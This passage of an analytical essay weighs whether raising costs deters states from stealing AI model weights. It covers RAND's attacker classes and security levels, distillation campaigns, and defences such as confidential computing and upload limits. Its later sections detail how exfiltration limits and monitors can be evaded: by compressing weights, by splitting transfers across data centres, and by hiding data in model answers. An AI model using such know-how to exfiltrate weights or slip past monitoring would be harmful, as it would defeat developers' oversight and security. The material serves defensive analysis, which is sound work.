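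### What would count as success

Fischerkeller and Harknett propose measures that don't require knowing what the attacker was thinking. The middle column of the table is theirs, and the last column gives the result they think it would be a mistake to demand.

| What to measure | Persistent engagement is working if | Deterrence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders in critical infrastructure | They stay only briefly | They stay out |
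| National interests under attack | Attackers can reach fewer of them | Attackers leave them all alone |
| Effects of the attacks | They are minor, even when added together | There are none |

Some of the evidence on the first measure counts against the doctrine. Volt Typhoon's stays lasted five years, and the BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted over a year on average. But we can't tell from these figures whether the stays would have been even longer without American operations. The figures can also mislead, because defenders who get better at finding old intrusions will report longer stays for a while, even if new intruders are leaving sooner.

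A fair test needs a comparison, as in the studies of car theft. Cyber Command's uploads to VirusTotal make one possible because their dates are public. Researchers could pair similar malicious programs, one that Cyber Command published and one that it didn't, and compare how long each stayed in use. If the published ones disappeared from victims' networks within a month and the others lasted six months, publication would probably be having an effect. However, Cyber Command chooses what to publish, and it may prefer malware that the attackers have nearly finished with.

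Recovery times would be the most useful figures for judging takedowns. Suppose a group needs six weeks to rebuild after each operation. If the United States strikes once a year, the group is out of action about 12 per cent of the time. If it strikes again six weeks after each recovery, the group is out of action half the time. But groups may learn to rebuild faster. If this one cut its recovery time to two weeks, strikes six weeks after each recovery would keep it out of action only a quarter of the time. Booters recovered faster after the second wave of seizures than after the first. Recovery times that grow with each operation would suggest that the attacker is running out of people, tools or places to hide.

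Researchers would also have to monitor the victims, because a group that loses its servers may hand its targets to another group working for the same government. If Volt Typhoon became inactive and a different Chinese group entered the same power companies' networks, the disruption would only have displaced the intrusions. The total time Chinese groups spent in those networks would be a better measure of the disruption's effect than one group's activity.

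Intelligence agencies could already have much of this information from watching attackers rebuild. They have good reason to keep their sources secret, but they could publish average recovery times without naming the groups. Until they do, outsiders can see that these operations interrupt attackers, sometimes for months, but can't tell whether the interruptions have any cumulative effect.

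## Whether cost deters a state that wants AI model weights

An intelligence agency that loses some servers can still attack its most valuable targets, which now include the weights of the leading AI models. A thief gets the benefit of the work behind a model without paying for it. The basic condition for an attack, *pG* > *C* + *qF*, applies to both intelligence agencies and criminal gangs, but the gain, *G*, is far larger for an agency.

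### Five classes of attacker

For a report on protecting model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research methods, uses the same classes. Each class's budget is an upper limit for a single operation.

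| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
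| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 even though a disgruntled employee has far less than $1 million to spend. Insiders already have access, and RAND judged that stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal gang.

The classes describe operations, so one agency can carry out both OC4 and OC5 attacks. OC4 operations are routine for a leading state, which can run more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the state cares about most. An OC5 operation that lasts three years takes 3,000 person-years, as many as 30 OC4 operations, and can cost as much money as 100 OC4 operations. It can also use access and infrastructure that the state has built over decades.

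These figures are expert judgements, and the experts agreed less about what states can do than about what criminals can do. Many of those who worked in national security told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What a state would gain

One estimate of *G* is what it would cost the state to build an equivalent model. Developers seldom publish their costs, so any current figure is an extrapolation. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on training Gemini Ultra, its leading model at the end of 2023. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, which would be 125-fold over three years. Even if each unit of computing had become ten times cheaper, training a leading model in late 2026 would cost about $2.5 billion.

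The cost of a final training run leaves out the research that comes before it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, but said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Those servers can be used for more than one model, so only part of that sum counts toward V3, but $5.6 million is clearly a small part of what V3 cost.

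If the weights are worth $2.5 billion to a state, a routine operation that costs $10 million is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.4 per cent. A defender who made the operation ten times as expensive would raise that threshold only to 4 per cent. For a top-priority operation at the full $1 billion, the threshold is 40 per cent. Cost alone is therefore a weak deterrent to routine attempts, but it could affect whether the state gives the theft top priority.

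Even $10 million may overstate what a routine operation costs the agency. Security analysts often price an attack by its parts, for example $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit for the Chrome browser. RAND points out that a state pays much less to reuse an exploit it already has.

### What still holds a state back

Some states can't afford the most expensive operations. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber forces, so a $1 billion operation would exceed its annual cyber budget, while a $10 million operation would take between 1 and 3 per cent of it. By contrast, the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training.

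For a large state, skilled people are probably scarcer than money. The director of the FBI has implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but few of them can have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The state also needs those few to spy on foreign militaries and prepare sabotage for a possible war. An agency that assigns 1,000 of its best people to stealing an AI company's model weights has to leave some of that work undone.

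Exposure adds to the cost of an attack because the tools that make it cheap are also used in other operations. Suppose the agency relies on an exploit and servers that ten other operations share, and losing them would cost it $50 million. A one in five chance of exposure then adds $10 million to the expected cost. That doubles the cost of a routine operation, but the operation is still worth the money at a 0.8 per cent chance of success.

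Punishment could add to the attacker's costs. If stealing the weights would gain a state $2.5 billion and the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the punishment would have to do $25 billion of harm to cancel the gain. Losing access to American chips might hurt China that much. But the US government said on 16 November 2026 that it would tighten its chip restrictions further, and China has less reason to hold back if it expects to lose the chips anyway.

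The agency must also judge whether a stolen model would be useful. RAND says that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it. At RAND's 2024 estimate of under $0.005 per thousand tokens, an intelligence unit could process a billion tokens a day for less than $5,000. A national service that handled a trillion tokens a day would cost less than $5 million daily but need a great many chips. The stolen model might also perform worse than the developer's product, since much of a product's quality can come from the software around the weights.

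A stolen copy also becomes outdated as the developer releases better models. An agency that expects to spend three years on a break-in can't be planning to steal the current model. It would want lasting access to the developer's systems so that it could take each new model, but the longer it stays, the more chances the developer has to notice.

### Other ways to get the same abilities

A state can get some of what it wants without copying the weights.

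| Route | What it provides | What the state still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A complete model that works at once | Chips to run it, and another theft to get the next model |
| Distillation | Selected skills of the original, in a model of its own | Access to the original, and chips for training |
| Open-weight models | A complete model, free | Patience, since they trail the best models by some months |
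| Recruiting staff | Know-how and judgement | Chips, data and people willing to move |
| Stealing research insights | Better methods for building many models | Chips, data and capable engineers |

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on answers collected from a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is legal and common, although some American developers restrict training competitors on their models' output. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

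In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the company accused Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If each exchange cost ten cents, Alibaba's would have cost about $15 million, not much more than one routine state operation.

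Banning accounts seems to have added little to the cost of distilling Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Companies can also keep up with new models more easily through distillation than through theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

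These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by an American policy group, cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts. The NSA, FBI and CISA made similar accusations that September in a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. They said the companies probably acted with the government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

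Sources disagree about how well distillation substitutes for the model weights. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House's Michael Kratsios says distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. CyberScoop reports that the advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy and "not merely a supplement". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

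Test scores don't settle the question, because a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models could come from distillation or from good Chinese research. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by that November. SCSP gives a later comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

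### Stealing the method instead of the model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole a year's worth of insights could do with 100,000 chips what would otherwise take almost 300,000. For a country that can't buy enough chips, these insights might be worth more than any single model, and they would also benefit the models it built later.

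Insights are also easier to steal than weights. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers, whereas researchers discuss insights, write them down and remember them. Experts at the workshop behind the report said that even the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They considered spying through people the most serious threat and thought that even an OC1 attacker could feasibly exploit former employees.

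A company can't stop all its staff from leaving, and some will work for competitors. A state may therefore be able to hire a researcher openly for far less than it would spend on a break-in. The researcher can't bring the weights but may remember which experiments failed, so the state wouldn't have to repeat them.

Insights take longer to use than weights because the state has to train a model with them. Some insights keep their value for years, while others give an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them or finds something better.

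### How substitutes change the calculation

If the state already has a substitute, stealing the weights is worth only the improvement over it. For example, if the weights were worth $2.5 billion to the state and it already had a distilled model worth $1.5 billion, the theft would add $1 billion.

| Operation | Cost | Chance of success needed without a substitute | Chance needed with the distilled model |
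|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $10 million | 0.4% | 1% |
| Top-priority | $1 billion | 40% | 100% |

The $1.5 billion figure is invented, but the same pattern holds whenever the state has a good substitute. The developer can then discourage theft without making it as expensive, but stopping the theft also achieves less, because the substitute still gives the state most of what it wanted. Once the substitute is more attractive than theft, making theft more expensive doesn't change the state's choice.

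The developer should therefore compare the routes a state could take before spending more to block any of them. It would gain little from spending another $100 million on guarding the weights if a state could get nearly the same benefit by recruiting two researchers. A state can also respond to better defenses by changing how it tries to steal the weights, for example by switching from hacking to bribery.

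The substitutes for theft are sometimes poor. Distillation can't give a state a model immediately, or an ability that the developer doesn't offer to customers. Outsiders can't collect answers from an unreleased model, so theft may be the only quick way to get it.

### What the developer doesn't pay for

A developer whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. If the thief sells a rival service, the developer loses customers. If an intelligence agency secretly uses the model for hacking, the victims are harmed but the developer may lose almost nothing. The thief can use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, so others could lose much more than the developer does.

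Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion, and that spending $300 million on defence would cut the chance of a theft from 20 to 5 per cent. The spending would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $75 million, so the developer won't do it. But the combined expected loss would fall by $825 million, well over twice the cost of the defence. A government that wanted the defence in place would have to contribute at least $225 million or require the developer to pay for it.

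Security has other drawbacks that fall only on the developer. The strictest measures limit who can work together, where they can work and how quickly they can try out ideas. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that these measures would slow research, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the delay. A developer that accepts the delay may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

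The competitor's security also affects how much the public gains. If three companies have models of about the same quality, a state that can't steal from one can try the other two, so protecting one company's weights may not stop the state from getting the ability. Europe avoided a similar problem by making immobilisers compulsory in all new cars. RAND has studied how a similar requirement might work for AI developers, drawing on rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It concludes that security standards need a capable institution behind them, compliance inspections, and penalties.

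### Is it futile?

A government that believes AI will decide the next war will value the weights at more than they cost to develop. If it values them at $100 billion, a $1 billion operation breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of success. No private company could make the theft expensive enough to discourage such a government. AI also keeps reducing the skilled work needed for a break-in, and a stolen model that is good at hacking could help with the next theft. The state needs to succeed only once, and the developer can't take the copy back. If the theft fails, the state can still distil the model or wait for an open-weight one. On this view, the developer spends heavily on security and slows its own research without stopping the state from getting what it wants.

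This case relies on two claims that are hard to reconcile. If distillation or an open model is nearly as good as the original, the weights can't be worth $100 billion more to the state than those substitutes. If the weights are worth that much because even a short lead could decide a war, delaying the theft by six months is also extremely valuable to the defender.

Stronger defences can deter some states even if others would spend whatever the theft required, because a state can run only a handful of top-priority operations at a time. If a developer's defences reliably defeat routine operations, the state has to decide whether the weights deserve one of those few places, ahead of an enemy's war plans or nuclear programme. Some states will decide that they do, but others will settle for a substitute, and smaller states may have to. To force that decision, the developer has to reduce the chance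 that a $10 million operation succeeds to a fraction of 1 per cent. That is still very difficult, but it doesn't require making the theft cost billions of dollars.

This reply seems right about most states, but deterrence through cost offers little protection against the one or two that want the weights most and have the best teams. Higher costs can still delay those states and limit how often they succeed. AI could weaken even that protection if it lets 100 people do what now takes 1,000, because an attack that had to be a top priority would become routine.

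There is very little public evidence about what states have decided. RAND counts one or two leaks of models that were among the best of their time, from Meta and Mistral, and neither appears to have been a state operation. The distillation campaigns provide indirect evidence. If Alibaba sent Claude 151 million requests in the middle of 2026, it probably didn't have a usable copy of Claude's weights. The Chinese government may not have had one either, or it may have had one and kept it from Alibaba to hide the theft.

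## What an AI developer can do to raise a state attacker's costs

A developer has to defeat almost all of a state's routine operations if it wants stealing its model weights to require a top-priority one. RAND describes what that might take in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker it defines.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
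| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, basic encryption, security updates within weeks |
| SL2 | Individual professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, testing by an outside company |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, a security team of about 100, four layers |
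| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. A strong defense against one doesn't make up for a weak defense against another, since flawless software won't stop a bribed employee from walking out with a disk.

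RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. If attackers get through each independent layer half the time, four layers would let through 6 per cent of attempts, and eight would let through 0.4 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, a $10 million operation to steal weights worth $2.5 billion would break even on average. But if one administrator's account controls three of the eight layers, those three count as one, so the developer has only six independent layers and 1.6 per cent of attempts get through.

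RAND defines its highest security level more cautiously than the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for that level, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

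### What has to start years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, is a first draft of requirements for the top level. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. According to the draft, an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. RAND used the same hedge but claimed this only for "most" such operations.

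The draft has 43 controls, each of which adds to an existing control in a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. Fourteen of them concern suppliers and purchasing. The list is far from complete, because this version covers only what a developer must plan years ahead:

- Buildings. Rooms with access to the weights need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leaks, and entrances with two interlocking doors.
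- Chips. Manufacturers have to design the security features into a chip before they finalise it, so a developer that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation.
- Organisation. A company needs staff and procedures to vet its employees and watch for insiders.

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. This would let a developer pay for the buildings and chips early but delay the slower working methods until a model needs them. But a spy already inside could copy the weights during those six months.

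### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every extra copy of the weights gives an attacker another target, and stealing the weights is only as hard as stealing the least protected copy. Each extra person with access also gives the attacker another way in. If each person with access has a one in 500 chance of working for a foreign agency in a given year, a developer with 1,000 such people has an 86 per cent chance of having at least one spy among them. With 100 people the chance is 18 per cent, and with 20 it is 4 per cent.

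At SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no more than 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network. Another group, of at most 100, could run their own code on the weights but take out only a little data. An attacker then has to find and recruit one of a few people, which takes time and risks exposure. The size of these groups was one of the experts' sharpest disagreements. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others said that such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

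Two-person approval further raises an agency's risk of exposure. If each employee it approaches has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, an agency that needs two employees faces a 51 per cent chance of being reported. The rule protects less against hacking, because an attacker might take over both employees' laptops with one exploit. At SL4, RAND therefore adds a wait of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that handles the weights, so that an intruder can't propose and approve a change overnight.

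Vetting employees makes it slower for a state to recruit an insider. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Under their scheme, everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews people in the top two levels and their referees. The company repeats the screening every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs. RAND suggests repeating it every six months for anyone with access to the model weights.

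Colleagues can also help spot insider theft. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is encouraging, but a company can't work out from this figure how many honest employees behave in the same way.

### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Developers can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can then copy them. Confidential computing prevents this. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area, and gives outsiders proof of which software is running there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes an industry group's definition of confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

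An attacker with an exploit for the server's operating system would then also need a flaw in the chip or in the approved software, or physical access to the chip. Getting any of these would use up rare tools and skilled labour. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the measure was an important next step.

Available chips don't yet provide enough protection. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the server's main processor for part of it, and that chipmakers didn't claim their chips could resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak separately. Possible fixes are to have the chip check the order of operations, or to allow only a few large operations that the developer has tested together.

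### Suppliers and decoys

A spy agency can tamper with equipment before the developer receives it. The SL5 draft calls for X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts, checks for counterfeits, and background checks on outside engineers. Encrypted traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so an agency that has secretly weakened one still has to break the other. Such variety increases the attacker's "work factor", according to NIST's note on this control, which uses the same term Saltzer and Schroeder used in 1975.

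Decoys increase an attacker's risk of exposure. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use, and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Many of its experts thought decoys ineffective, although they caught professional testers early in the Tularosa experiment. Decoys may work better against an outsider, who could well open the fake copy while searching an unfamiliar network, than against an agency that has recruited one of the developer's engineers and probably already knows where the real copy is.

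### Limiting outgoing data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights, unlike most secrets, are very large files. A developer that limits how much data can leave its servers might be able to prevent theft of the weights even after an attacker has taken over the servers.

Copying a terabyte (8 trillion bits) out of a network takes about 93 days at one megabit per second and about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. The main burdens on the attacker are the time and the risk of discovery during the copying.

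The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 English words a second. In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT produced about 100 billion words a day, which is over a million words a second. At that rate, a thief who replaced every answer with stolen data could send out a terabyte in under two days. Customers would notice, so the thief would have to hide the data in a small part of the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to shrink that part further. A separate system checks whether the model could plausibly have produced each answer, since hidden data would make answers deviate from the model's expected output.

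RAND suggests that at SL4, developers limit outgoing data to about 5 per cent of the model's size per year and enforce the limit with hardware, such as a deliberately slow cable. Stealing the whole model would then take about 20 years. The experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, while others said they would fail and severely harm that work.

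### How a thief gets round the limit

A thief can make the file smaller. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model about 16-fold, then restored most of its ability with further training on about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training used. They suggest that a much larger model might shrink 160-fold, but they inferred this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals.

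They also assume that the defender has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the theft each day. The thief's chance of finishing a copy that takes *T* days is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this to a one-terabyte model and a limit of one megabit per second. The third column assumes a thief as hard to notice as the spies in Mandiant's investigations, who went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. The last column assumes a 5 per cent chance of discovery each day.

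| Compression | Time to copy | Chance of finishing unseen, typical spy | Chance of finishing unseen, 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 59% | 1% |
| 4-fold | 23 days | 88% | 31% |
| 16-fold | 5.8 days | 97% | 74% |
| 160-fold | 14 hours | Over 99% | 97% |

Even without compression, the typical spy would probably get away with the theft. Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices and stops it, or if the model loses its value before the theft is complete. RAND's 5 per cent limit could delay a theft long enough, since the theft would take 20 years and few models will still be worth stealing by then. But 16-fold compression would cut the 20 years to 15 months, and 160-fold compression would cut them to about six and a half weeks. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its actual size.

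A thief can also get around a transfer limit by splitting the file. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each allow one megabit per second, a thief with access to all ten can take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days, so the limit has to cover all copies together. Some models also consist of many specialised parts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities.

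Network limits do not prevent physical theft. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) notes that weights must leave a data centre either through its internet connection or physically, such as on a hard drive. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, staff may take data out of the isolated network only on devices that hold less than a hundredth of the weights. A thief would need at least 100 such devices to steal an uncompressed one-terabyte model, but only seven after 16-fold compression. The benchmark therefore also limits the total to 50 gigabytes a month and requires several people to approve each removal.

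The SL5 draft bars sites from sending each other weights over a network, so staff have to carry them on encrypted drives. This creates a new physical route for attackers, but anyone who steals a drive would also have to steal its key to read the weights.

Alarms also matter for the building. Under the draft, guards must respond to a break-in within 15 minutes if the secret material is in a GSA-approved container, and within five minutes if it is in the open.

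### How secure developers claim to be

Thiergart (2025, *Security*) noted in a May 2025 talk that developers didn't say publicly which of RAND's security levels they had reached. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have had some SL4 measures, and that others were well below that. She co-leads the task force and talks to these companies, but she didn't publish evidence for this estimate.

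AI developers' public commitments at the time were modest. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since. Anthropic has announced protections that include limits on outgoing data, but announcing such limits is not by itself a claim that they can stop states.

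The SL5 draft is better evidence of what developers could not do in early 2026. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it but didn't necessarily endorse all of it. If chips with the required protections weren't yet for sale, no developer could have met the draft's requirements, however much it spent on security.

Outside checks could be weak even at SL5. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify that its buildings meet the standard, and a chief who has spent years and a great deal of money on a building has a reason to approve it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

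### The price in slower research

Strict security changes how researchers work. At SL3 they can no longer use popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings, because those tools give full access to the weights. At SL4 they would probably have to rebuild the usual machine-learning software or do without it, because it relies on too much outside code for anyone to review. A 24-hour wait for each change to the protected code also adds ten days to a project that needs ten changes, one after another.

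The SL5 draft separates the weights from most of the research to limit the damage. Only systems that need the weights go into a "weight enclave", where researchers can't write code interactively and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs. Researchers can experiment more freely on the wider isolated network outside the enclave. But each enclave has to fit inside one building, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other, so a developer that trains a model across several data centres might have to stop.

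Thiergart said in her talk that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they divided information among staff as strictly as US secret programmes do. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Both claims are informed opinions rather than measurements. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow work down, and nobody has published a comparison of research speed before and after a developer adopted them.

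A developer could measure how much a security rule slows research by introducing it in one team several months before the others and comparing how many experiments each team completes. This would at least replace a general argument about productivity with an estimate for each rule. The developer could then drop rules that delay research by a week and barely inconvenience an attacker.

### What only governments can supply

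For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from AI companies, government and other organisations what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance, and better sharing of threat information ranked second. The national strategy is mainly a job for the government. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that some recommendations could expand Irregular's market.

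Some costs are beyond a company's power to impose:

- Warnings. An intelligence agency may learn from a foreign network that spies are targeting a developer, and which tools they plan to use. The developer can act on this only if some of its staff have clearance to see it.
- Vetting. A company can check public records and interview referees, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a top-priority operation.
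- Attribution. A developer can keep good logs, and Brown and colleagues recommend hidden watermarks that identify a stolen copy of the weights. These are cheap and fairly robust, but they help only if someone gets to examine the copy. A spy agency can keep it on its own machines.
- Retaliation. A company can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats. Even the US programme that lets private companies hack foreign criminals excludes foreign government agencies.

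Involving the government has drawbacks. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff aren't American citizens. IFP doesn't expect companies to pay for enough security themselves, so it proposes that the government build and own highly secure data centres for AI, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

### Testing whether costs have risen

Schechter's cost to break gives the developer a number to aim for. The developer can estimate it by hiring teams to try to steal a harmless file as large as the weights. RAND recommends giving such teams plenty of money, the system's design and code, and an employee's login.

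Suppose ten attempts this year cost an average of $200,000 each, and six succeed. Each success then costs about $333,000. If attempts next year cost $500,000 each and only two in ten succeed, the cost per success rises to $2.5 million. The teams should try several routes, including bribery and break-ins, because the cheapest route determines the attacker's cost.

Cheaper AI could hide an improvement in defences by lowering attackers' costs. The developer should therefore repeat last year's attack twice, first with last year's tools to measure what the new defences achieved, and then with the latest models to estimate what attackers would pay now. If the first attack costs three times as much as it did last year but the second costs less than last year's, the defences have improved but the weights are still cheaper to steal than they were.

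RAND also suggests placing software next to the weights and having it repeatedly try to send data out. The developer can record how much gets through and how long the security team takes to notice. If sending out a compressed copy of the weights would take six days and the team usually takes ten to notice, the developer needs a tighter limit on outbound data or faster detection.

Showing that routine state operations would almost always fail is much harder. If ten attempts in a row fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.4 per cent would take about 750 failures in a row. No developer could hire that many expert teams, but AI attackers could make the attempts on a replica of the network. The median successful Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used $168 of computing, and at that price 750 runs would cost about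 $126,000.

Those runs would still leave out human spies and any exploits that only states have. IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies and Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and physical intrusion. That would be a more realistic test, if the agencies were willing to risk exposing their best tools on a company's network.
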